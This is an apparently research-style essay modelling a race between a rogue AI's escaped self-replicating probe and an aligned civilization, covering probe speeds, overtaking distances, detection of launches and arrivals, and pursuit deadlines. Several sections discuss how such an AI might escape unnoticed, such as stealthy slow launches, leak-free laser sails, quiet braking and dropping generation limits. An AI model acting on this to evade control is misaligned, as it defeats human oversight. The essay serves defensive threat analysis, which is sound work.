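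Dust and gas are much denser inside a galaxy than between galaxies. Sandberg finds that with the usual estimates of grain sizes, interstellar dust limits a probe's speed much less than the need to brake does, though newer evidence suggests that large grains may be more common than astronomers thought. Interstellar gas hits a fast probe like a beam of protons. At 87% of the speed of light, it delivers about 46 kilowatts per square metre to the probe's front, which a thick shield could in principle handle.

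The rogue AI's first probe faces the same problems, but without the fleet. Suppose it has to survive the flight, brake, find material, build industry, and copy and relaunch itself. If it has a 90% chance of success at each of these five steps, it completes all of them 59% of the time. If the chance is 50% at each step, it completes them about 3% of the time. The expected rogue share is this overall chance of success multiplied by the share a successful lineage would take, so an unreliable probe reduces the expected loss as directly as a slow one.

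If each probe independently has a 50% chance of success, launching ten instead of one would raise the AI's chance that at least one succeeds from 50% to 99.9%. An AI that has time for only one launch may also have had no time to test the design, and nobody can repair the probe after it leaves.

Luck matters much less after the first success. Barlow suggests that each of the first settlements would send out between 1,000 and 10,000 probes, although later settlements would need to send fewer and some would send none. If one of the first settlements launched a thousand probes and each had a 1% chance of success, all of them would fail about once in 23,000 cases. Neighbouring settlements could also notice a region where probes keep failing and send more there. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, states that, in general, the expansion continues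 as long as probes replicate faster than they fail.

These odds assume that failures are independent. That is reasonable for failures caused by dust, but all copies of a machine share its design faults. If the refinery can't handle a common kind of rock, a thousand copies will fail on that rock just as one would. An aligned civilization that tested its probes at home would have an advantage that the rogue lineage couldn't gain by making more copies.

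One probe can therefore be enough to start an expansion, but a launch can fail. Whether a hurried AI could launch a probe at all depends on the probe's size. Barlow's probe would be a set of cooperating machines, with robots that explore and mine and a slow assembler that turns what they mine into parts for a large factory. The robots, the assembler and the fuel for the voyage would weigh around ten million tonnes in total. An AI that briefly controlled a few factories could hardly send that to another star, though it might manage one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne probes.

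### Whether anyone could build the machine

Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, and a reader of Centauri Dreams objects that appealing to "sufficiently advanced" technology doesn't help, because we don't know whether such technology is possible. The most persistent reply comes from Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa. In the abstract of *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), Ellery reports 3D-printed electric motors that might be able to use materials found in every star system, and a way to print circuits for neural networks, and concludes that self-replicating machines are feasible. Ellery's group has also extracted aluminium from simulated lunar soil and used it to print working hardware, according to Planetary Perspectives' *Cosmic Clue*.

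Another objection is that copying errors would build up over generations until the machines stopped working. Ellery answers that error-correcting codes can protect the instructions and precise measurement can keep the parts within tolerance. Barlow adds that filling the galaxy would take about 4 × 10¹¹ copies, far fewer than the 10¹⁶ or so cell divisions in a human lifetime. This is a decent reply, though a body can also discard many of its faulty cells. Error correction would also help a rogue lineage by keeping its goals the same from copy to copy. Ellery proposes a built-in limit on the number of generations, but a rogue AI would leave it out.

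Raw material looks like a smaller problem. Ellery argues that stars with at least a tenth of the Sun's proportion of heavy elements can form planets, and that most stars in the Milky Way's disc have that much. Debris that falls onto nearby white dwarfs (the remains of burnt-out stars) has roughly the same composition as our asteroids.

Recent work has brought the whole machine only a little closer. *From Early Concepts to Lunar Hypertelescopes* (2026) describes studies that used heat, microwaves and 3D printing to make building elements from simulated lunar soil, which is far easier than making the printer itself. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) discusses universal constructors, programmable machines that could build anything physically possible, including copies of themselves. It states the expectation that simpler machines can be proved capable of building one, but does not provide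 a proof.

Ellery's results show that some parts are possible, but a self-replicating machine must make every part it needs, including the equipment that makes the parts. Wiley replies that life already does this. That seems to me a strong point, because living things show that physics allows self-copying machines, but no living thing refines metal on an airless asteroid or builds a starship. It therefore seems likely that someone could eventually build such a probe, but much less likely that anyone will soon.

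### What the quiet sky tells us

If one working probe can fill galaxies, why has none filled ours? Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from 2.6 million galaxies. Probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of light speed could have reached us from 388 million.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, asks how many separate origins it would take to fill the universe by today. The model has three parameters: the rate λ at which each galaxy produces a self-spreading "infection", the speed u at which it spreads, and the earliest time at which one can begin. Every infection expands as a sphere, with no delay for building, and a galaxy that it reaches stays infected permanently. For a given speed and starting time, the infected fraction today follows the same rule as in Olson's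 model:

f = 1 − exp(−kλ),

where kλ is the average number of arrivals (Olson's N), counting infections that began in the galaxy itself. When infections spread between galaxies, k grows with the cube of the speed.

Kipping's most cautious assumption is that expansions could begin 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. This allows 2.8 billion years for the oldest known rocky planets to form and another 4.5 billion for life to develop as slowly as it did on Earth. If expansions then spread at a tenth of the speed of light, one origin per 240,000 galaxies would be enough to have filled half the universe by now. If they could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one per million galaxies would be enough, or about one per billion if they spread at near the speed of light. Filling 99.9% of the universe instead of half takes only about ten times as many origins.

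These numbers measure how far an unopposed lineage can spread, not how two rivals would divide space. Kipping's model counts an infected galaxy the same way whoever infected it, and a second front that arrives later changes nothing. If Earth launched one rogue probe and a thousand aligned ones, all at the same speed, the infected region in the model would be the same size as if the rogue probe had left alone. λ counts only infections that take hold, so every lineage in the model has already survived the risky first trip.

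Our existence is weaker evidence that λ is tiny than it seems. Kipping explains that observers like us can arise only where no infection has arrived, so even in an almost completely filled universe, they would all live in the gaps. If we reason as though we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist (the Self-Sampling Assumption), we can therefore infer little about how full the universe is from the fact that we live in a gap.

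A rival rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, gives more weight to theories on which more observers exist. More observers arise when λ is high, but if it is too high they have nowhere to live, and Kipping finds that the rule favours a universe about 63% full. That result depends on accepting the rule and on observers and infections becoming more common together. Philosophers have not agreed on which rule to use, so the 63% is better read as showing how much the choice matters than as an estimate.

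A universe with many civilizations could also look quiet for less philosophical reasons. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues show that if settlements eventually die out, a galaxy can contain many of them while Earth goes unvisited for a long time. If 3% of star systems are usable and settlements last a million years, there is roughly a 10% chance that no one would have come here in the past million years. In one simulation with small clusters of settlements, the chance was about 89%. Older visits might have left no trace that geologists could find. But this explanation works better for mortal civilizations than for self-repairing machines, and it weakens the longer settlements last. Armstrong and Sandberg add that we would be unlikely to notice a single Dyson swarm in a distant galaxy.

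Even if the sky is quiet because successful origins are rare, we can't infer from the silence why they are rare. An origin requires life, intelligence, a decision to launch and a probe that works, and any of these could be the rare one. If life almost never begins, almost nobody has tried to launch a self-replicating probe, and the absence of such probes is very weak evidence about whether one from Earth would succeed.

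## Racing outward from the same starting point: head start, speed and resources

In the simplest race between two expansions, whoever reaches a place first keeps it. The rogue probe leaves the solar system, the aligned civilization's probes follow D years later, and both sides fly straight to their targets at constant speed. The two sides don't fight, and no probe fails.

### Where the later probe catches up

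A rogue probe with speed v₁ reaches a place at distance L after L/v₁ years. An aligned probe with speed v₂ arrives D + L/v₂ years after the rogue launch. The two arrive together at the distance

L = D / (1/v₁ − 1/v₂),

with L in light-years and the speeds as fractions of the speed of light. The rogue lineage gets everything nearer than L, and the aligned civilization gets everything beyond it. Sandberg gives the same condition as a rule for when a faster ship is worth waiting for. The table applies it to a delay of 100 years. These distances, like all the figures below that have no named source, are calculated here.

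| Rogue speed (share of light speed) | Aligned speed | Overtaking distance (light-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 112 |
| 90% | 99% | 990 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 11,000 |
| 99% | 99.1% | 98,000 |
| 99% | 99.0001% | 98 million |
| any | the same | never |

The distance of 98,000 light-years is roughly the width of the Milky Way, so a sphere of that radius around Earth contains the galaxy's whole disc. The rogue lineage would therefore get our galaxy, and the aligned civilization would get almost all the others. If both sides travel at the same speed, the one that leaves first reaches every destination first.

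The formula also works in an expanding universe if the probes keep re-accelerating to a constant speed and L is a comoving distance. A year then means the time that light needs to cover one comoving light-year. Only about 16.5 billion such years remain, so a later side with too small an advantage never catches up. After a century's delay, the smallest useful advantage is about six parts in a billion. For probes close to light speed, that is 1.8 metres per second. Above that threshold, the rogue share falls with the cube of the advantage:

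| Speed advantage of the later side | Rogue share after a 100-year delay |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.8 metres per second | 100% |
| 2.3 metres per second | 50% |
| 4 metres per second | 9% |
| 10 metres per second | 0.6% |
| 100 metres per second | 6 parts in a million |

In this idealized race, a speed advantage of ten metres per second, a sprinter's pace, would decide which side gets nearly the whole reachable universe.

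### Waiting for a better ship

In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", a crew travels for 500 years to Alpha Centauri and finds it full of humans who left later in faster ships. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, works out when it makes sense to wait for the faster ship. If today's best ship needs τ₀ years for a trip and speeds double every h years, a traveller who waits t years arrives after

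t + τ₀ · 2^(−t/h)

years in all. Heller finds that the top speed of vehicles doubled about every 15 years between a steam locomotive of 1804 and the Voyager 1 spacecraft in 2015. At that rate, someone facing a 100-year trip should wait 33 years and would then arrive 55 years from now. Once a trip takes less than about 22 years, waiting no longer pays. The answer is very sensitive to the growth rate. An earlier calculation that Heller cites assumed 1.4% a year instead of 4.7%, and the quickest arrival at Barnard's star, six light-years away, was then 712 years off.

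Heller does not claim that the historical trend will continue, but the reasoning behind the rule does not depend on it. Waiting another year gets a ship to its destination sooner if the percentage gain in speed is larger than one year as a percentage of the travel time. For a 20-year trip, the speed has to grow by about 5% a year. For a billion-year trip, growth of one part in a billion is enough, which matches Sandberg's figure for near-light speeds. An aligned civilization should therefore send probes to the nearest stars early, with whatever engines it has, and can work much longer on the probes it sends to distant galaxies.

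Once engineers reach the speed ceiling, waiting gains nothing, and each further year adds to the rival's lead.

### How resources turn into speed

Sandberg assumes a civilization that can turn matter completely into energy. It builds probes out of a fraction f of its mass and uses the rest to power them. Each kilogram of probe then gets (1 − f)/f kilograms' worth of energy, and the resulting speed is

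v = c√(1 − f²).

Probes travel at 87% of the speed of light if half the mass goes into them, and at 99.5% if a tenth does. The Lorentz factor γ is the ratio of a moving object's total energy to its energy at rest. It equals 1 for an object at rest and grows without limit as the object approaches the speed of light. In Sandberg's model, γ is 1/f, where f is the fraction of the mass that goes into probes, so a civilization that doubles its resources and launches the same fleet doubles γ. Doubling γ adds much less speed when γ is already high. Going from γ = 2 to γ = 4 raises the speed from 87% to 97% of light speed, while going from 20 to 40 raises it from 99.87% to 99.97%.

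This is why the richer side wins when both start together and can watch each other. It sends probes of the same mass to the same targets and uses its extra resources to make them faster. The poorer side can give up most targets and send a few very fast probes to the best ones. If the richer side sees this, it can still win those targets by concentrating its own resources, though it may then get some of the others later than it wanted. The poorer side's best hope is therefore to be unpredictable.

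Once probes reach the speed ceiling, more money can't make them faster, and Sandberg describes the competition that follows as something like a lottery. Each side launches extra probes in the hope that one arrives slightly early or that the rival's probe fails on the way. The richer side can launch more probes, and it can take the safe targets and leave the poorer side to gamble on the risky ones.

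Neither side needs many resources to expand on a cosmic scale. Sandberg considers a plan in which probes reach every target in the reachable universe at the same time, with about 27% of the available mass going into the probes. According to the study, one solar system's mass could then send 5.4 million kilograms to each of 10²² targets, although the study's formula gives ten times that much. Arriving everywhere at once saves energy because the slowest probes go to the nearest stars, but it is a serious mistake against a rival, who could reach those stars first.

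### Where the ceiling might be

The need to brake limits the top speed of probes with crude engines, as the rocket masses for fission and fusion showed. It limits speed less for an ideal engine that turns matter into light and uses the light as exhaust. By Sandberg's figures, a probe with such an engine must weigh 3.7 times as much as its payload to stop from γ = 2, and 19.9 times as much to stop from γ = 10.

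Dust sets a limit that depends on the probe's mass. A grain destroys the probe if the impact releases more energy than holds the probe's atoms together, which for diamond is about 66 million joules per kilogram. Sandberg's upper limit on the Lorentz factor is therefore

γ = 1 + km / (m_dust c²),

where k is that binding energy per kilogram and m is the probe's mass. A one-kilogram probe that might hit a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram has to stay below 63% of the speed of light. A one-tonne probe could in principle survive the same grain at γ = 294. A rich launcher can thus buy some extra speed through weight.

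Smaller dust grains wear a probe down even if they don't destroy it. Hoang (2016) estimates in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* that dust could strip about half a millimetre from a small craft's surface over a short interstellar flight at a fifth of the speed of light. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) points out that the layer protecting a craft from oncoming gas is also the part most exposed to dust.

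Gas and light become the main problem at higher speeds. The table combines thresholds from Sandberg and from Yurtsever and Wilkinson's *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (2015). Its last column shows how far a lineage with a 100-year lead would get at each speed before a rival travelling at almost exactly the speed of light caught up.

| Effect | γ | Share of light speed | How far the lead lasts (light-years) |
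|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with gas produce pions, a kind of short-lived particle | 1.3 | 64% | 180 |
| Collisions with gas produce antiprotons | 9.1 | 99.4% | 16,000 |
| A probe shaped like a one-metre cube gets hot enough to melt iron | 12.2 | 99.7% | 30,000 |
| A one-metre rod with a front of one square centimetre gets equally hot | 96 | 99.995% | 1.8 million |
| The afterglow of the Big Bang causes heavy drag | 100 million | almost exactly 100% | past the edge of the reachable universe |

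Yurtsever and Wilkinson treat the first threshold as the safe limit inside a galaxy. (They give it as 69% of light speed, but a Lorentz factor of 1.3 corresponds to 64%.) This limit seems too cautious for machines behind a thick shield, and the safe limit is probably higher still in the emptier space between galaxies.

The last column matters only if one side can go faster than the other. If the rogue lineage cannot exceed 99.4% of light speed but the aligned civilization finds a way to, the rogue lineage's century-long lead could be worthless beyond 16,000 light-years. If the same physics limits both sides to 99.4%, the rogue lineage keeps its lead at every distance.

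### Taking the nearby stars first

A side that starts with fewer resources can also gather more on the way. In Sandberg's example, Group 1 has 80% of a solar system's resources and sends its probes straight to a destination 200 light-years away at 83% of the speed of light, arriving after 240 years. Group 2 can reach only 55% of the speed of light, so the direct trip would take it 361 years. It first spreads through the nearby stars, pools the resources it finds, and then launches for the destination.

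Sandberg treats those resources as evenly spread, at 0.004 solar systems per cubic light-year. After t years of spreading, group 2 controls a sphere whose volume grows as t³, and its far probes can reach γ = 1 + kt³, where k depends on the density of resources, the speed of the local expansion and the mass of the fleet. Its total time to a destination at distance d is then

T(t) = t + (d/c)(1 + kt³) / √(kt³(kt³ + 2)).

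The first term is the time group 2 spends gathering. The second is its travel time, which falls quickly towards the minimum that light would need as t increases. The best choice of t is about 12 years, which gets group 2 there after 214 years, 26 years ahead of group 1. If group 2 gathers for less than seven years, it is too slow to arrive first, and if it gathers for more than 40, it leaves too late.

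The example leaves out build time. Sandberg acknowledges that a long build time could defeat the strategy, and here it would. The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away, so group 2 needs almost eight years to get there. If it then needs Sandberg's 40 years to put the star's resources to use, the far probes leave after about 48 years. Even at 99% of the speed of light, they reach the destination in year 250, ten years after group 1. The strategy works better over longer distances. With the same delay, group 2 would reach a target 2,000 light-years away about 340 years before group 1.

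Sandberg also says that group 1 made a mistake. It had faster probes and could have claimed the nearby stars before launching for distant ones. So the strategy works only against a rival that leaves nearby stars unclaimed. The nearest hundred stars are a negligible share of the reachable universe, but an aligned civilization that skipped them to aim at distant galaxies might let the rogue lineage use them to overtake it.

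### A rogue that starts poor

The rogue lineage is in group 2's position, and at first is worse off. The aligned civilization's greater resources don't settle the race, because that advantage ends once the lineage has built up industry around its first star. One star is enough to launch probes at whatever the speed ceiling turns out to be. Sandberg calculates that even for γ = 100 million, a civilization would have to harvest a region with only 464 times the radius needed for γ = 2, and a single solar system is already enough for γ = 2.

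The overtaking formula can therefore mislead if v₁ is the speed of the first probe. Suppose the probe leaves at half the speed of light for a star ten light-years away. It arrives in year 20 and builds for 40 years, and in year 60 the lineage launches new probes at 90% of light speed, which we can take to be the ceiling. The aligned civilization launches at the same speed in year 100. It keeps the solar system but gets nothing else, because the lineage launched at full speed 40 years earlier. Even in the direction where the lineage has to fly back past the Sun, starting ten light-years behind delays it by only 11 years. With speeds of 50% and 90%, the formula would wrongly give the aligned civilization everything beyond 112 light-years.

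Now suppose that the aligned civilization launches in year 40 instead. Its probes are then first at every place except the one star that the rogue lineage already holds. A change of 60 years in the response delay moves the rogue share from almost nothing to almost everything. (Launch dates in between can split the sky, since the two expansions start from different stars.)

The race depends on which side first launches at ceiling speed. The rogue lineage can do this only after its first probe has flown to a star and the lineage has finished building there. With the same star and a 40-year build time, that would happen in year 140 if the first probe flew at 10% of light speed, and in year 1,040 if it flew at 1%. If the aligned civilization starts building in the year of the rogue launch and works at least as fast as the lineage will, it reaches the ceiling first, with a lead of at least the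 escaped probe's flight time. If taking Mercury apart took 31 years, as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate, the civilization would have decades to spare in the example above.

Starting to build a few years earlier gives one side a large advantage while industry is still growing. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers rivals who both want to surround the Sun with collectors. Four years after the first mover begins, its collecting area has grown about 80-fold, so a rival that starts then would have to invest about 80 times as much to catch up. Between two stars, this advantage is temporary because growth stops once a star is fully enclosed. The aligned civilization and the rogue lineage then have about one star's power each. If both sides have the same maximum power, the difference that matters is the head start in years, which remains after their power evens out.

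This also means that a lineage that keeps improving can stay ahead of probes launched later from home with better engines. The forum post *Relativistic Colonization* describes probes that carry a whole society and do research as they travel. If such a probe speeds up from 99% to 99.9% of light speed on the way, it beats both slower probes that left earlier and later ones that left home at 99.9%. A commenter objects that the probe would have to bring everything it collects up to its own speed or stop for it, and that a straight flight at 99% would be quicker than a winding one at 99.9%. The first point is a good objection to gathering fuel in flight. The second is weaker for a lineage that stops at galaxies, because the extra speed saves 0.9% of the travel time, enough to let a route swing about eight degrees to either side without losing time overall. Over the 300 million light-years or so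 between stops, there should be plenty of galaxies within that angle.

### How permanent a permanent lead is

A lead of a century at equal speed never shrinks on paper, but it's a very thin lead to hold for billions of years. A lineage with stops 100 million parsecs apart stops about 50 times before the edge of the reachable universe. If the aligned lineage took about four years less than its rival at each stop, it would cancel a 100-year head start by the time both reached the edge. (The later stops cost less than the early ones, because each year then covers less of the comoving map.)

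Differences in route could matter even more. A hop that zigzags by one degree is 0.015% longer than a straight one, which adds about 50,000 light-years over 100 million parsecs. Two probe designs for the same nominal speed could also easily differ by more than the six parts in a billion that decide the race to the edge. *Electromagnetic forces on a relativistic spacecraft in the interstellar medium* (2017) estimates that gas slows a one-gram craft with a front of one square centimetre by about two parts in a million on the way to Alpha Centauri, which is hundreds of times that margin, though heavier probes would lose much less.

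If such differences were random, a century's lead would hardly matter in the most distant galaxies, and each side might win about half of them. The early side does have one lasting advantage, because it can take the best stopping places first and force its rival onto worse routes. The equal-speed result therefore seems trustworthy within our galaxy and its neighbours, but less and less so further out, where most of the reachable universe lies. For either side, a small but consistent advantage in engines or build time is probably worth more there than a century's lead.

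Sandberg, citing *Outrunning the law* (Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2015), notes that a group can outrun its pursuers permanently if it settles places that the expansion of space will carry out of their reach. Even a slower group can do this with a long enough head start. A lineage held to 99% of light speed would need to leave about 165 million years before a rival travelling at almost light speed to be sure of staying ahead to the edge of the reachable universe.

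### What the last bit of speed is worth

In a 2026 forum thread, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, the computer scientist Wei Dai questioned "strategy-stealing". This is the idea that a side with good values can keep its share of the future by copying whatever its rivals do. Dai doubted it partly because rivals in space might burn more and more resources to grab a larger share. One question in the thread was how much of its wealth a civilization would spend to go slightly faster than its rival.

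The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that a civilization can send "an absurd number of probes" at nearly maximal speed for a tiny fraction of its resources, so spending more would not help. He called this a cached view rather than a worked-out one. Dai answered with a language model's argument that each step closer to light speed takes far more energy than the last, and that a probe that has to brake and build must carry a lot of mass. Another commenter found this too vague and pointed out that once a probe's speed has enough nines (as in 99.9% of light speed), one more makes no meaningful difference. Dai accepted the point about nines but thought a side could still gain by sending more ships.

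Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed adds less than 3% to the volume that probes can settle, so the commenter is right that extra nines make little difference to a civilization without rivals. But if rivals launch at the same moment, the faster side arrives first everywhere. If one side has a century's head start and maintains at least 99.9999994% of light speed (eight nines, or a Lorentz factor of about 9,000), no rival can overtake it inside the reachable universe, even at the speed of light, so the early side gains nothing by going faster.

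Eight nines would also take surprisingly little energy. With no waste, a 30-gram replicator with an ideal engine for braking would need about a thousandth of a second of the Sun's total output. Sending one probe to each of Ord's 20 billion galaxies would take about nine months of that output. Real machines would waste most of the energy, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) says it is unclear how quickly anyone could harvest a star. It also raises the concern that racing could use up much of what the racers are after. Still, Greenblatt's guess about the resources required looks right by a wide margin. Surviving the trip is a much bigger obstacle than energy. By Sandberg's formula, the gas inside our galaxy would hit each square metre of the probe's front with about two trillion watts.

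## How long the escaped probe can still be headed off

Until the rogue probe reaches a star, it is one machine with no factory, and the aligned civilization can still get to its destination first. Suppose that the star is s light-years away, and that the rogue probe travels at speed u and a pursuer at speed v, both as fractions of the speed of light. The pursuer arrives first if the response delay D is less than

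s(1/u − 1/v).

This is the overtaking formula rearranged to give the longest delay the civilization can afford. If the probe flies at 10% of light speed to a star 10 light-years away and the pursuer flies at 90%, the civilization has about 89 years to launch. If the probe flies at 90% and the pursuer at 99%, it has about one year. If the probe already flies at the speed ceiling, it has no time at all. (These figures, and all those below that have no named source, are calculated here.)

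Missing this deadline costs one star. The lineage then has to build for τ years before it can launch anything, so a pursuer that leaves within

s(1/u − 1/v) + τ

years still arrives before the first onward launches. This later deadline matters far more, because it also decides who gets to everywhere else first. No direct route from the Sun to another star is longer than the route that passes through the lineage's star. So if the aligned civilization sends probes in every direction by then, and the lineage's new probes are no faster, the civilization is first at every other star.

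| Distance to the star (light-years) | Rogue speed | Pursuer speed | Years to launch and arrive first | Years to launch and arrive before onward launches (τ = 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 89 | 129 |
| 10 | 50% | 90% | 9 | 49 |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 1 | 41 |
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 10 | 50 |

The launch therefore forfeits nothing until the probe arrives, when it forfeits one star. Nearly everything else can still be saved until shortly before the first onward launches (11 years before them in the second row). Evicting a lineage that has already landed would mean attacking an established colony, which may be much harder than getting there first.

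Both deadlines somewhat overstate the time available. If the civilization has no launcher that can reach 90% of light speed, the years it spends building one count towards D. A pursuer also needs time to prepare after it arrives. If building telescopes and weapons at the star takes five years, the nine-year window shrinks to four and the one-year window closes.

A craft meant only to destroy the probe could leave out the braking fuel and be far lighter, but it would have to hit the probe in flight. After five light-years, an error of one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) in the estimated direction puts the probe's expected position off by about 1.5 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Waiting for the probe at the star, where it has to slow down, looks much easier.

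### Where the probe is going

A pursuer needs to know which star the probe is heading for, but the probe's rough direction is nearly enough to identify it. At 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, the density Sandberg uses, about 17,000 stars lie within 100 light-years. On average, only about one is within one degree of any given line from the Sun. The probe could leave in a misleading direction and turn later, but it would need more mass at launch. With a fission engine at half the speed of light, a one-degree turn requires about 30% more mass, and a ten-degree turn requires about 12 times as much.

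If the civilization knows only that a probe left, it has to occupy every star the probe might be heading for. At Sandberg's density, there are about 17 stars within 10 light-years, 130 within 20, and 17,000 within 100. These counts are a little high. *The 10 parsec sample in the Gaia era* (Reylé, Jardine and colleagues, 2023) lists 336 systems within 32.6 light-years, where Sandberg's density would give about 580. *The Initial Mass Function Based on the Full-sky 20-pc Census* (2023) lists roughly 3,600 stars and brown dwarfs within 65 light-years, where his density would give 4,650. One expedition can cover a whole system, so about 10,000 expeditions would probably be enough for everything within 100 light-years.

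A civilization with large solar collectors in space could easily launch even 17,000 probes. If each were like Armstrong and Sandberg's 5-kilogram antimatter design and launched at 99% of the speed of light, the fleet's kinetic energy would equal about 80 years of humanity's present energy use. The Sun emits that much in about a ten-thousandth of a second, though making the antimatter would take additional energy.

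The slower the escaped probe, the more such a fleet can save. If the fleet launches five years after the probe, it beats a probe travelling at half the speed of light to every star more than about five light-years away, so only the Alpha Centauri system is at risk. With the same delay, a probe travelling at 90% of the speed of light could reach about 2,000 stars before the fleet.

### What a launch would reveal

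Fast launches are hard to hide because they take so much energy. Launching one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne fission probes at half the speed of light takes about 4.9 × 10²⁰ joules, or roughly nine months of humanity's present energy use. By the same rocket formula, a 30-gram replicator travelling at only 10% of light speed needs a rocket of less than 400 grams. A one-gigawatt power station could supply its launch energy in two days. No real fission engine could be that small, but a probe with a much heavier engine would still be far easier to hide than the 35-tonne one.

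An AI trying to leave undetected has a reason to choose a slow probe, which would give the aligned civilization decades to get ahead of it. Better engines weaken this trade-off between stealth and speed. The antimatter probe needs about 1/180 of the fission probe's launch energy and travels almost twice as fast.

Most research on detecting spacecraft concerns alien ships around other stars. Centauri Dreams' *To Detect a Starship* (2012) reports the engineer Robert Zubrin's 1995 estimate that the Hubble Space Telescope could see a photon rocket, which uses light as its exhaust, from about 300 light-years away. *Novel Technosignatures* (2020) lists the rocket's visible output as 120,000 terawatts, about 6,000 times humanity's total power use, so the ship would have to be enormous. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) adds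 that a ship driven by nuclear explosions might give off flashes of hard X-rays.

A rogue AI could instead push its probe with a laser. Breakthrough Starshot, a discontinued project to send tiny sails to Alpha Centauri, would have needed 100 gigawatts or more, according to *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (2022). Some of a launch beam usually misses the sail. In *SETI via Leakage from Light Sails in Exoplanetary Systems*, Guillochon and Loeb (2015) calculate that radio telescopes could pick up this leakage from a microwave launcher 326 light-years away for tens of seconds at a time. But Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Search for Technosignatures* that nothing leaks if the beam fits the sail exactly.

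The aligned civilization would be far closer than any of these observers. A source that shines evenly in all directions looks about four trillion times as bright from 10 AU as from 326 light-years. Even a laser whose beam fits its target perfectly gives off waste heat. Someone watching the right part of the solar system would probably notice a launch, and someone who missed it might still find the empty launcher or the AI's records. If the AI has lost at home, its computers may hold the best evidence of where the probe went.

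Once its engine is off, a small probe is very hard to find. Hoang and Loeb (2020), in *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects*, calculate how large a fast craft must be for the James Webb Space Telescope to detect its heat. The craft must be about 400 metres across at 100 AU, about 100 metres at 10 AU, and half a metre at 1 AU. They note that most sky surveys discard objects that move too quickly. At 10% of light speed, a craft 10 AU away can cross the width of the full Moon in about seven minutes. At half the speed of light, a craft travels from Earth's orbit to 100 AU in 28 hours.

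### What an arrival would reveal

The probe has to brake, which may make it detectable again. If the 35-tonne fission probe brakes from half the speed of light over one year, its engine runs at about 80 gigawatts. Even if all that power came out as visible light, Hubble could see it from only a quarter of a light-year away, based on scaling down Zubrin's estimate. A telescope on Earth, 10 light-years away, would need a mirror about 100 metres wide, and would have to be pointed at the right star and able to cope with its glare.

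Light from the probe's arrival at a star s light-years away would also take s years to get home, and a pursuer travelling at a fraction v of light speed would take another s/v years to fly out. At 90% of light speed, a pursuer would reach a star 10 light-years away 21 years after the probe did. If the build time is 40 years, that is still 19 years before the first onward launches. With the same speed and build time, a pursuer that waits to see the arrival would be too late to prevent those launches from stars more than about 19 light-years away.

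An aligned craft already at the star has a much better view. A quarter of a light-year is more than 15,000 AU, and a telescope like Hubble could see the engine from about 500 AU even if only a thousandth of its power became visible light. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science* notes that exhaust from a ship approaching at near light speed looks brighter from ahead, which also helps the waiting craft.

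The rogue AI could brake more quietly with a magnetic sail, which pushes against the thin gas between stars and burns no fuel. *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017) estimates that such a system would add a lot of mass and probably many decades to a mission, which would also give the pursuer more time. Zubrin expected the sail's low-frequency radio waves to be detectable from thousands of light-years away. Another design would use a laser back home to brake a sail, but an AI that has lost control of the solar system couldn't rely on anyone there to keep the laser running.

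### A race for Wolf 359

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong applies this reasoning to two rival AIs. If the stronger one detects the weaker one's fleet and learns its target, it can send a faster fleet and arrive first. Otherwise, the weaker AI may capture a star and launch again from there. In the post's example, the weaker AI takes Wolf 359, a dim star 7.9 light-years away, and the stronger one takes others at similar distances, such as Lalande 21185. If both then expand at the same speed, each has the advantage among stars closer to its own base, and they split the galaxy in proportions that are hard to predict.

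The post's general point is sound, but it is wrong to use Ross 154 as an example of a star that Wolf 359's owner would win. Ross 154 is about 15 light-years from Wolf 359 and only 9.7 from the Sun, so the stronger AI could go there from home. A star on the far side of Wolf 359 would be a better example.

The post describes better prospects for guarding a system that someone already holds. It suggests about 100 telescopes for the asteroid belt, one for each planet and its moons, and more for the icy bodies further out. Once a telescope finds an intruder, one nuclear explosion would probably destroy it. This plan assumes an intruder as visible as Project Daedalus, a 1970s design for a 54,000-tonne starship. The post estimates that Daedalus could reach only 6% of the speed of light if it carried enough fuel to stop. At that speed it would take 131 years to reach Wolf 359, so a pursuer at 90%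 of light speed could leave 122 years later and still get there first.

A ship like Daedalus is therefore easy to see and to beat. The dangerous probe is a small, fast one, which the post's telescopes would have trouble finding by its heat alone. If a telescope can see a half-metre craft only within 1 AU, covering everything within 50 AU of a star takes at least 125,000 telescopes, even if each could watch every direction at once. Guarding the system looks feasible mainly because the probe, though nearly invisible while coasting, has to brake with an engine of many gigawatts, which telescopes could see.

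Jordan Stone also thinks defenders might stop self-replicating craft fairly easily, unless the craft have time to multiply in uninhabited space. Stone's *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026) suggests surrounding star systems with fields of debris that would destroy anything arriving near light speed. This seems better suited to stopping missiles than probes, since a probe designed to land will already have slowed down. But Stone's exception for uninhabited space supports occupying nearby stars early, even if nobody has confirmed a launch.

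### Surprise and long shots

Sandberg concludes that the side with the most resources wins "unless it is surprised", and surprise is probably the AI's best chance. In the lottery between sides at the speed ceiling, Sandberg puts the chance of winning at the ratio of the two sides' resources, so an AI with a thousandth of the aligned civilization's resources would have about one chance in a thousand. At a target the civilization doesn't know about, the AI's chance is the chance that its probe works.

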